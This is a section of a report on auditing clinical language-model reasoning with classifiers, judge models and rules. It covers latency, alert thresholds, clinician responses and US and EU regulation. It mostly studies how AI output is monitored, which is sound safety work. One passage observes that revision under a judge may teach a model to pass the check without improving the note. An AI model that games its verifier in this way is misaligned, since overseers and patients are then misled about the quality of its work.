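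| | Local classifier | Cloud judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 99.20% |
| Average time per check | 39.0 ms | 568.8 ms |

The gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The cloud judge alone misclassified eight messages, and the classifier alone misclassified 11. But the classifier had trained on messages from the same generator, often about the same scenarios, while the judge had no examples. When the researchers held out whole scenarios, they used an untrained version of the classifier's language model with a simple classifier on top. Its accuracy averaged 87.0% and fell to 60.0% on one scenario, so the trained classifier might also do worse on unfamiliar topics.

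None of the four rules concerns medical accuracy. A classifier that applied them correctly would reject the apixaban answer because it recommends a drug, and would reject the correct dose of 2.5 mg for the same reason. Clinical experts also didn't review the full set of messages. The study is useful evidence about speed, but it doesn't show that a model this small could audit clinical reasoning.

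The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which the local classifier settles the easy cases and escalates the rest. The classifier gives each message a probability p of breaking a rule, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

- p below the lower threshold: allow
- p between the thresholds: ask the cloud judge
- p at or above the upper threshold: block

With thresholds from 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.05 and 0.95, the cascade escalated 1.9% to 6.2% of messages and reached an accuracy of 99.4% to 99.7%, slightly better than either model alone. A single threshold of 0.5, with everything above it going to the judge, was less accurate than either model alone, at 98.4%. Violations that the classifier missed never reached the judge, and the judge cleared some that the classifier had caught. The single threshold also sent nearly half of the messages to the cloud.

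An average check in the two-threshold cascade would take about 50 to 74 milliseconds (39 plus 1.9% to 6.2% of 569), but an escalated message would still take about 0.6 seconds. The escalation rate depends on how clearly the classifier separates good text from bad. A smaller classifier with 23 million parameters took only 5.2 milliseconds per message but escalated 16.1% of them. The escalation rate could be much higher on real clinical statements.

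Larger local models might do better. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared 14 open models that a hospital could run itself, testing them on complete records of cancer patients. A model with 30 billion parameters was about as accurate as the best models with 70 billion, and faster. However, the models were weaker at following treatment over time and at interpreting numbers, and the apixaban error involves both.

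### A time budget for eight steps

Suppose the audit checks an eight-step trace, with one check per step. In Broyde and Joshi's study, the cloud judge averaged 0.57 seconds per check on the company messages and 1.61 seconds on a set of harmful and harmless medical requests. Multiplying these times by eight gives a rough budget.

| Method | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Local classifier, one step after another | 8 × 0.039 s | 0.3 s |
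| Cloud judge, one step after another | 8 × 0.57 s to 8 × 1.61 s | 4.6 to 12.9 s |
| Cloud judge, all steps at once | The slowest of eight calls | 0.6 to 1.6 s, often longer |
| Ablation of five concepts | 5 further model runs | 5 times one run, or about one run in parallel |

The times per check were measured from a single laptop, sending one request at a time. The totals are only illustrative, because they were calculated as if checking a medical step took as long as checking a message for tone or privacy. The judge took almost three times as long on the medical requests even though they were much shorter, so text length can't explain the difference. A hospital needs to time the checks with its own prompts on its own network.

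Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing or the cost, and the wait still lasts as long as the slowest call. If one call in 20 is unusually slow, the chance that at least one of eight is slow is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The hospital should therefore base the time limit on the slowest calls it observes, not on the average.

Some stages can't run in parallel because each needs the result of the one before. Software has to extract the claims from a trace before it can check them, and using a language model for the extraction adds at least one more call. *MedGuards* (2026) uses separate model calls to detect, locate and correct errors in clinical notes. It averaged 6.99 seconds per note, compared with 1.61 seconds for a single call to the same model. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from patient records using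 at least three calls in sequence. A version that rewrites its text in three steps takes 9.5 times as long, and its developers warn that this may rule it out where time is short.

The time needed for ablation is the hardest to estimate, because the model must answer again for each deleted concept. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports answering times for three models working without supporting documents. The median was 0.9 seconds and the mean 2.9, so the slowest model took roughly 7 seconds per question. Five further runs in sequence would therefore take about 4.5 seconds for the median model and 35 for the slowest. A model that writes a long trace before every answer would take longer, and the control runs on the unaltered question would add to the total.

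### Using verification to decide which notes a small model keeps

Escalation can also apply to the model that writes the text. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) at Optum, a US health services company, had a small model write clinical notes and passed the notes that failed verification to a larger one, GPT-4.1. The small model has 4 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer computer.

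Both models wrote notes from 250 synthetic doctor-patient conversations. After each draft, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked whether the conversation supported each claim, whether the note was complete, and whether its sections were consistent with each other. It also rated the severity of unsupported claims. A note that failed went back for revision, for up to three rounds in total.

The small model kept 188 of the 250 notes (75.2%), and the other 62 went to GPT-4.1. The combined system produced an acceptable note for 99.6% of the conversations, compared with 98.4% for GPT-4.1 alone. The difference was three notes, two of them from conversations about trauma that GPT-4.1's provider had refused to process.

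Verification made the small model usable but slow. Only 26.8% of its first drafts passed, and each round needed at least 12 calls to the judge. A note took a median of 171.6 seconds, compared with 60.5 seconds for GPT-4.1 under the same checks. Difficult notes would take longest, because they went through three rounds with the small model, at about 81 seconds each, before GPT-4.1 started. This delay is probably acceptable for a note that a doctor signs after the visit, but not for an emergency order.

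The combined system also cost 1.74 times as much as using GPT-4.1 for everything, because the judge accounted for nearly all the spending. Conversations still went to a hosted judge, so the system didn't keep patient data inside the hospital.

"Acceptable" here means acceptable to the judge, and no clinician checked its decisions. The same judge accepted only 32.4% of the reference notes supplied with the conversations, rejecting the others mostly as incomplete. There is some evidence that its verdicts are informative, since the notes the small model kept were closer in wording to the reference notes than the ones it passed on. But revision usually moved a note further from the reference while raising its completeness score, so repeated checking may partly teach a model to pass the check.

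This system compares a note with a conversation, which is easier than judging whether an inference is sound. A hospital could apply the same routing to reasoning traces, but the share of work a small model could handle on its own might be very different.

### Timings from live systems

None of the clinical timings above comes from a working hospital, where many requests arrive at once and each check may have to wait for the record system. The best-known live example, in Kenyan clinics, checks clinicians' decisions rather than model traces. *A Proactive EMR Assistant for Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (Pan, Liu and You, 2026) describes an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests what to ask next. Its design targets for a planned workstation total 650 to 1,530 milliseconds per suggestion, and the researchers tested the assistant on only ten scripted conversations.

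*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports live timings from outside healthcare, for a system at Uber that checks every request to a customer-facing AI agent and every reply before anyone sees it. Models hosted by outside companies couldn't consistently meet the target of less than 100 milliseconds. A 30-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token had a median time of 95 milliseconds on Uber's own servers.

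The smallest model Uber tried, with 3 billion parameters, took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the larger one approved at least 99%. A hospital that chose its checker by speed alone could block much of the good advice. Uber's checker decides whether a request is within an agent's job, so these results don't show how well a similar model would judge a diagnosis.

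### When the audit runs out of time

Every synchronous check needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the check exceeds it. The software can release the answer without a warning, hold it until the check finishes, or release it with a warning that lists what wasn't checked.

When a check times out in the system by Elimelech and colleagues, the model carries on. That is reasonable for mathematics exercises, but in a hospital, a check that timed out without a warning would look like a pass. The system by Bhat and colleagues, by contrast, returns "No solution" instead of an answer if the model still can't satisfy the rules after five corrections.

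Whether to keep waiting depends on what the remaining checks are likely to catch. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × d × H > D

Here p is the probability that the answer contains a harmful error, d is the share of such errors that the unfinished checks would catch, H is the harm if the error reaches the patient, and D is the harm caused by the delay. A hospital can rarely put exact numbers on these, but the formula shows that a weak checker isn't worth a long wait even when the stakes are high, because d is small. It also shows that the same check can justify a delay at discharge but not in septic shock, where D is larger.

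Holding the model's answer does not always delay treatment. A clinician who already knows which antibiotic to give can give it while the answer is held. But if the answer feeds directly into an order, holding it delays the treatment too.

For most emergency orders, the best default is probably to release the answer with a specific warning if the quick rules have passed. The clinician can act on "bleeding risk not checked" more easily than on "audit incomplete", because it identifies what to look at. Holding the answer is easier to justify at discharge, or when the model is about to change the record itself. Whether the answer is released or held, the unfinished check should keep running, because its result may arrive in time to correct the decision.

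A time-out belongs in the log as an unchecked case, like an empty summary. Time-outs are unlikely to be random. Longer traces contain more steps to check, and in the study of clinical text tasks by Wu, Xie and colleagues, they were associated with larger losses of accuracy. The cases that time out may therefore be those that most need an audit, and a pass rate that excludes them will look too good.

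In the apixaban case, the rule that compares 68 kg with today's weight should finish well before a judge model assesses the bleeding risk. Once that check fails, the software shouldn't wait for the judge. It can withhold the 5 mg recommendation at once and show the clinician both weights with their dates.

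## Deciding when to interrupt a clinician, and how clinicians respond

The decision to interrupt is easy in the apixaban case, because a rule can catch the old weight by comparing two numbers, and correcting it changes the dose. Most other checks return a score, such as a judge model's estimate of how likely a step is to be wrong, and the hospital has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alert. A low threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound advice. Clinicians who see too many false alerts start to ignore all alerts, which is known as alert fatigue.

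### How a threshold sets the workload

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 23% contain an error, the rate Kenaston and colleagues found for GPT-4 on oncology notes. Suppose also that the audit flags 80% of the faulty recommendations (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the sound ones (its specificity).

errors caught: 230 × 0.80 = 184

errors missed: 230 × 0.20 = 46

false alerts: 770 × 0.20 = 154

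Clinicians get 338 alerts, and 54% of them are right. At two minutes each, the alerts take about 11 hours to review, including about 5 hours on alerts that wrongly flag sound advice.

A stricter threshold usually lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The table adds an invented stricter setting and an error rate of 9%, close to the rate Braitsch and colleagues found in newer models' traces.

| Faulty recommendations per 1,000 | Sensitivity, specificity | Caught | Missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
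|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 80%, 80% | 184 | 46 | 154 | 54% |
| 230 | 60%, 95% | 138 | 92 | 39 | 78% |
| 90 | 80%, 80% | 72 | 18 | 182 | 28% |
| 90 | 60%, 95% | 54 | 36 | 46 | 54% |

The same audit becomes more annoying to clinicians when the model improves, because a larger share of its alerts are false. When the model's error rate falls from 23% to 9%, nearly three-quarters of the alerts are false, even though the checker is as accurate as before. A hospital that upgrades its model should therefore reconsider its alert thresholds.

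If the checker's score is a reliable probability p that the advice is wrong, interrupting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

B is the harm that a correct alert prevents, and C is the harm that a false one causes. If B is nine times C, the software should interrupt whenever p, the probability that the alert is correct, is above 10%. But C isn't constant, because each false alert makes the clinician less likely to read the next alert.

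Checking a trace step by step adds to the false alerts. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a sound eight-step trace is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

About a third of sound traces would then raise an alert. The share is lower if the false flags tend to fall on the same traces, for instance because the checker misreads certain abbreviations. The checker would have to wrongly flag only about 0.6% of steps to bring the share down to 5%. Requiring two flagged steps for an alert would cut it to about 6%, but would miss a trace whose only error is a wrong weight. It is better to interrupt only when correcting the flagged step would change the recommendation.

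### Holding released errors under a budget

A fixed threshold doesn't limit how many errors get through, because the model and the patients change over time. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) proposes a method that adjusts the threshold as results come in. The paper's example is a hospital that runs its own small model and updates it every week. The hospital's contract allows no more than 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check of doses, contraindications or guideline citations.

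The model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The software releases an answer only if this confidence meets the threshold in use, which is one of 15 possible thresholds. A fixed rule, called the verifier, marks every answer as a pass or a fail, including those the software held back.

To decide whether a threshold is safe, the software places a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 for each threshold. After every answer that the threshold would have released, it multiplies the stake:

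pass: stake × (1 + λα)

fail: stake × (1 − λ(1 − α))

The error budget is α, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the answers failed at exactly the budgeted rate, the stake would on average stay the same, and at a higher rate it would shrink. In either case, the stake has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so a large stake is good evidence that the failure rate is below the budget. The software then uses the most permissive threshold that has passed this test. The test stays valid however often the hospital checks it, unlike an ordinary significance test, which becomes unreliable if someone keeps checking until it gives the desired result.

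The hospital releases nothing until a threshold qualifies, and the evidence for that takes time to build up. With a 5% budget and δ set at 5%, the correction for testing 15 thresholds requires a stake to reach about 490. Even with the largest bets the software makes, that takes nearly 240 passes without a failure. Each failure halves the stake and adds about 27 more passes.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions, and it stayed within its budget in all 480 runs. On MedQA, it released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. But the budget for MedQA and the other three medical sets in their main results was 20%, four times the limit in their hospital example. When they arranged questions in deliberately difficult orders, the method stayed within budget in all 16 settings but released nothing in nine of them, although they claim in the abstract that it keeps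 releasing answers in every setting. The formal guarantee is also slightly looser than a strict cap, because it allows a margin above the budget that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers.

The guarantee depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier misses half of the real errors and raises no false alarms, a measured failure rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. In the apixaban case, a verifier that relied on the patient's weight as given in the trace would pass the 5 mg dose, and the confidence score wouldn't help, because the model would probably repeat that dose all five times. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that harms outside the verifier's scope need other safeguards, and they leave judge models, which also make mistakes, to future work.

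If a rule is quick enough to check before the clinician sees the answer, the hospital can block every answer that fails it. The method is more useful when the result comes after the clinician has seen the answer.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The closest live test of an automated audit is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It audits clinicians' notes rather than a model's reasoning trace, so it can show how clinicians respond to warnings about their own decisions. They may respond differently to warnings about a model's advice. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a senior colleague to consult.

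*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the electronic record so far to GPT-4o whenever a clinician leaves one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications). The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
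| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which they must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next, even if the clinician was still typing. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Penda added the green checkmark because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was still coming.

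Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late feedback was no use. The software slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once, a problem that had not shown up in testing. Penda reworked the code until the average response took less than three seconds.

For the 2025 study, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

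The raters applied a demanding standard, and the published figures imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). The raters also judged care from the written record, so some of the improvement in history-taking may just be better notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

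Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A clinician who took green to mean "correct" would therefore often have been wrong. A hospital could avoid giving that impression by listing what the software checked, such as "weight and dose checked", instead of showing general approval.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

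Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a more rigorous test of patient outcomes in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

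Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result probably differs in direction from the raw percentages because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics, and failure rates may differ between clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The confidence interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with the tool having no effect.

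Clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to agree that these clinicians' diagnoses were appropriate (odds ratio 1.74), their treatment plans appropriate (1.71) and their notes comprehensive (1.68).

Notes can improve while outcomes stay similar, partly because treatment rarely failed. Suppose a fifth of the failures come from treatment errors, and the tool prevents 13% of those errors. It would then prevent 2.6% of failures, about 5 per 10,000 patients, or two or three in the whole AI group. A trial of this size could not detect so small a difference. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as death or hospitalization could take more than 100,000 patients.

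A note can also improve without changing the patient's care. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever, or in how many patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, though these comparisons involved small groups. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less room for improvement. Clinicians in the two trial groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned, and some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear.

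The result is consistent with a useful effect, no effect, or slight harm, but it rules out a large benefit in clinics like these. It does not show that the tool is safe in rare emergencies, because the trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilization or referral.

### What happens to red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases.

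Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses they followed it partly or not at all. A hospital therefore can't assume that an alert was wrong just because a clinician overrode it. Switching off every check that clinicians often ignore might remove some that were right.

Penda had the same problem when it introduced the tool. Korom and colleagues tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check was still red. For clinicians without access, the software recorded its alerts but didn't show them. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the other clinicians, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who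 didn't. In the first month, before this effort began, the reduction in diagnostic and treatment errors was also small and statistically uncertain.

The left-in-red rate is convenient but easy to misread. The software checks the note, so a clinician can clear an alert by editing the text without changing the treatment. A hospital that ranks its staff by this rate gives them a reason to do so. The hospital should also read a sample of cleared alerts to see whether the treatment order changed.

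Staff reports are another way to monitor a system after launch, but they catch only the problems that someone notices. Penda's safety reports during the 2025 study contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. That is reassuring about obvious, serious harm, but nobody would report advice that led to a slightly worse drug choice. Reviewing a random sample of alerts, as the 2026 trial did, is better at finding such errors.

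### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians can fail by ignoring correct warnings. The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. It is unusual for a system to be wrong in 30% of cases after giving ten correct suggestions, so the effect may not be as large in practice.

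Flawed AI suggestions can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

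Evidence from live care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomized trial, looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had received the chatbot's help from notes by those who hadn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

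An audit is also automated advice, so clinicians may follow it when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall. Besides wasting time, some of the 154 false alerts in the example above might therefore lead a clinician to change a correct dose.

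### Does seeing the reasoning help?

A model's reasoning gives a clinician something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested both possibilities in a randomized experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and images. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

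Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without help and 7.2 points above the group that saw a plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% if they saw the plain version, and 80.0% if they saw the list of five. These figures don't support well the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

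The reasoning didn't make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers than a bare diagnosis did. Part of the benefit came from more accurate advice, since the model got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage over the plain diagnosis remained after adjusting for this, but there was no significant difference in cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong.

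The experiment also suggests that radiologists paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation was wrong, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when both were right (90.8%). This does no harm to the individual patient, but it means a hospital can't expect clinicians to report faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

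Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each on their own. The physicians then saw a model's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

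When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomize the sources. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have rated its sources generously, so the citations may not have caused the difference.

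In the apixaban case, just linking to the 2024 note would make the wrong dose look better documented. Showing the note's date next to today's weight would reveal the problem.

Studies disagree about how easily bad AI advice misleads physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

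These studies differ in their tasks, their models and how obvious the errors were, so it is hard to say how often a persuasive explanation will mislead a physician. But they give hospitals little reason to rely on clinicians to find errors by reading the trace. The audit should point to the specific claim that failed and show the evidence against it.

### A workable review procedure

A hospital could combine AI Consult's three levels with a separate reviewer, such as a pharmacist for drug doses. Only errors that would change an urgent decision would interrupt the treating clinician. The interruption should be short enough to read at a glance:

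> This advice was based on a weight of 68 kg from 12 March 2024. The latest weight is 58 kg, from 5 October 2026. At 58 kg, the label's dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.

Less urgent flags would go to the reviewer, who would see the case in this order:

1. The clinical question and the current record, with dates, but not the model's answer. The reviewer writes down a provisional answer.
2. The flagged claim in the model's own words, next to the evidence the model used and the latest entry in the record.
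3. The model's recommendation, with a recalculated version if a rule can supply one.
4. The rest of the trace with its citations, and a list of any checks that didn't finish.

The reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects the advice, and gives a reason if the alert was wrong. In the apixaban case, a pharmacist who had already worked out a dose of 2.5 mg from the current record would be unlikely to accept 5 mg just because the trace looked careful.

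This order is a judgement based on the experiments above. Writing down an answer first takes time, so it suits discharge decisions better than emergency orders. The evidence on timing is mixed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most when clinicians saw them before forming their own view. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. But those studies measured how well clinicians diagnosed patients with AI help. A reviewer has to notice when the AI is wrong, and an independent answer is more useful for that.

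The reviewer also needs to see some cases that the audit passed, to find out what it misses. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, the audit passes 662, and 46 of those contain an error. A reviewer who checks a random 100 of the 662 will find about seven errors. From that result, the hospital can estimate that between 3% and 14% of the passed recommendations are wrong. That range corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 67% to 89%, which is imprecise but enough to reveal a checker that misses most errors. Even if the sample contained no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

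As with the validation set, the reviewer shouldn't know the audit's result for these cases, and a second reviewer should check some of them independently. The software can mix passed and flagged cases in one queue and hide the flags until the reviewer has given a verdict.

The reviewer should oversample some passed cases, especially drug doses, discharges and traces whose checks timed out. When the reviewer finds a missed error, the hospital should search other recent traces for the same mistake. For instance, if the error was using an outdated weight from an old note, the software may be retrieving the wrong entry for every patient whose weight has changed.

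## What regulators require of records, review and time-critical software

A hospital that follows this review procedure will accumulate traces, verdicts and reviewers' notes about real patients. The laws and guidance described here regulate the software that gives the advice, the record system that displays it and the patient data in both. None of them mentions reasoning traces, so a hospital has to work out how they apply to an audit.

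### The US test for unregulated decision support

The FDA regulates software for diagnosing or treating patients as a medical device unless the law exempts it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from monitors and similar equipment.
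2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not a patient.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets the statute, so a developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, finds some helpful clarifications in the revision but no fundamental deregulatory shift.

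Under the FDA's interpretation, software that gives a single specific answer doesn't meet the third criterion. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The label gives one dose for the apixaban patient, so the FDA probably wouldn't enforce those requirements against software that recommends a dose from the label. This exemption depends on what the software is for, so software that sometimes gets the dose wrong could still qualify, and exempt status isn't evidence that the advice is accurate.

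An audit that shows warnings to clinicians is also decision support, so the same test applies. Clinicians can review a warning from a rule that displays both weights and the label's cutoff, but not one from a judge model that returns only a score.

### Time-critical decisions

The FDA says software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Software that fails the criterion remains under FDA oversight as a device but isn't banned.

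The guidance doesn't define "time-critical" in minutes or hours. It gives pairs of examples instead:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
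| Estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

Alarms for sepsis and stroke are also devices, and so is software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from a patient's daily readings, so the category includes more than obvious emergencies.

Software that gives advice during resuscitation or septic shock would therefore almost certainly be regulated as a device. Software that advises on a routine apixaban prescription probably would not be, and software that gives discharge advice might or might not be, depending on how soon someone has to act. An audit that finishes in one second may make emergency advice safer, but it doesn't exempt the software, because the criterion concerns the time the clinician has to review the basis for the advice.

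### Can a reasoning trace be the basis?

The FDA recommends giving clinicians much more information than a reasoning trace contains. The software or its labelling should state the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the output should include relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values.

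The FDA considers it useful for clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, and a trace could help show this. Even an unfaithful trace could serve this purpose if the "basis" of a recommendation means the evidence and rules that justify it, because a clinician can check those whatever produced the answer. But if "basis" means what led the software to its answer, an unfaithful trace gives the clinician the wrong basis.

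The FDA's examples support both readings. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes the test because it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports missing inputs. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, partly because the clinician can't find out which key variables influenced its recommendations.

For the apixaban dose, the software can satisfy the first reading without a reasoning trace by showing the label's three criteria, the patient's dated values and the label's version. This is harder when no written rule covers the decision. If the software advises sending a patient home, the trace may be the only account of which findings mattered, and the developer would need other evidence, such as substitution tests, that those findings affected the advice. A developer would be unwise to rely on the trace alone in either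 case. The large commercial providers return at most a summary of it. A full trace could run to thousands of words, and the FDA advises developers to avoid information overload.

The FDA also notes that some developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations. A hospital should ask for the results and ask whether the tests included wrong advice, since seeing GPT-4's reasoning didn't help radiologists reject its errors.

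### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, but its main duties for medical software don't apply yet. They cover systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The most relevant are in Articles 12 to 14, 19 and 26:

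| | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | Assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
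| Information for users | Supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the use of its logs | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |

The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require them to include the model's reasoning. A hospital could therefore meet the logging duty and still have too little information to audit that reasoning.

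In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed these duties. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment systems as one reason. The full list of amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the five articles above unchanged and sets two dates:

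| Type of high-risk system | Examples in health care | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Emergency patient triage; deciding who is eligible for public health services | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices, including much diagnostic and treatment software | 2 August 2028 |

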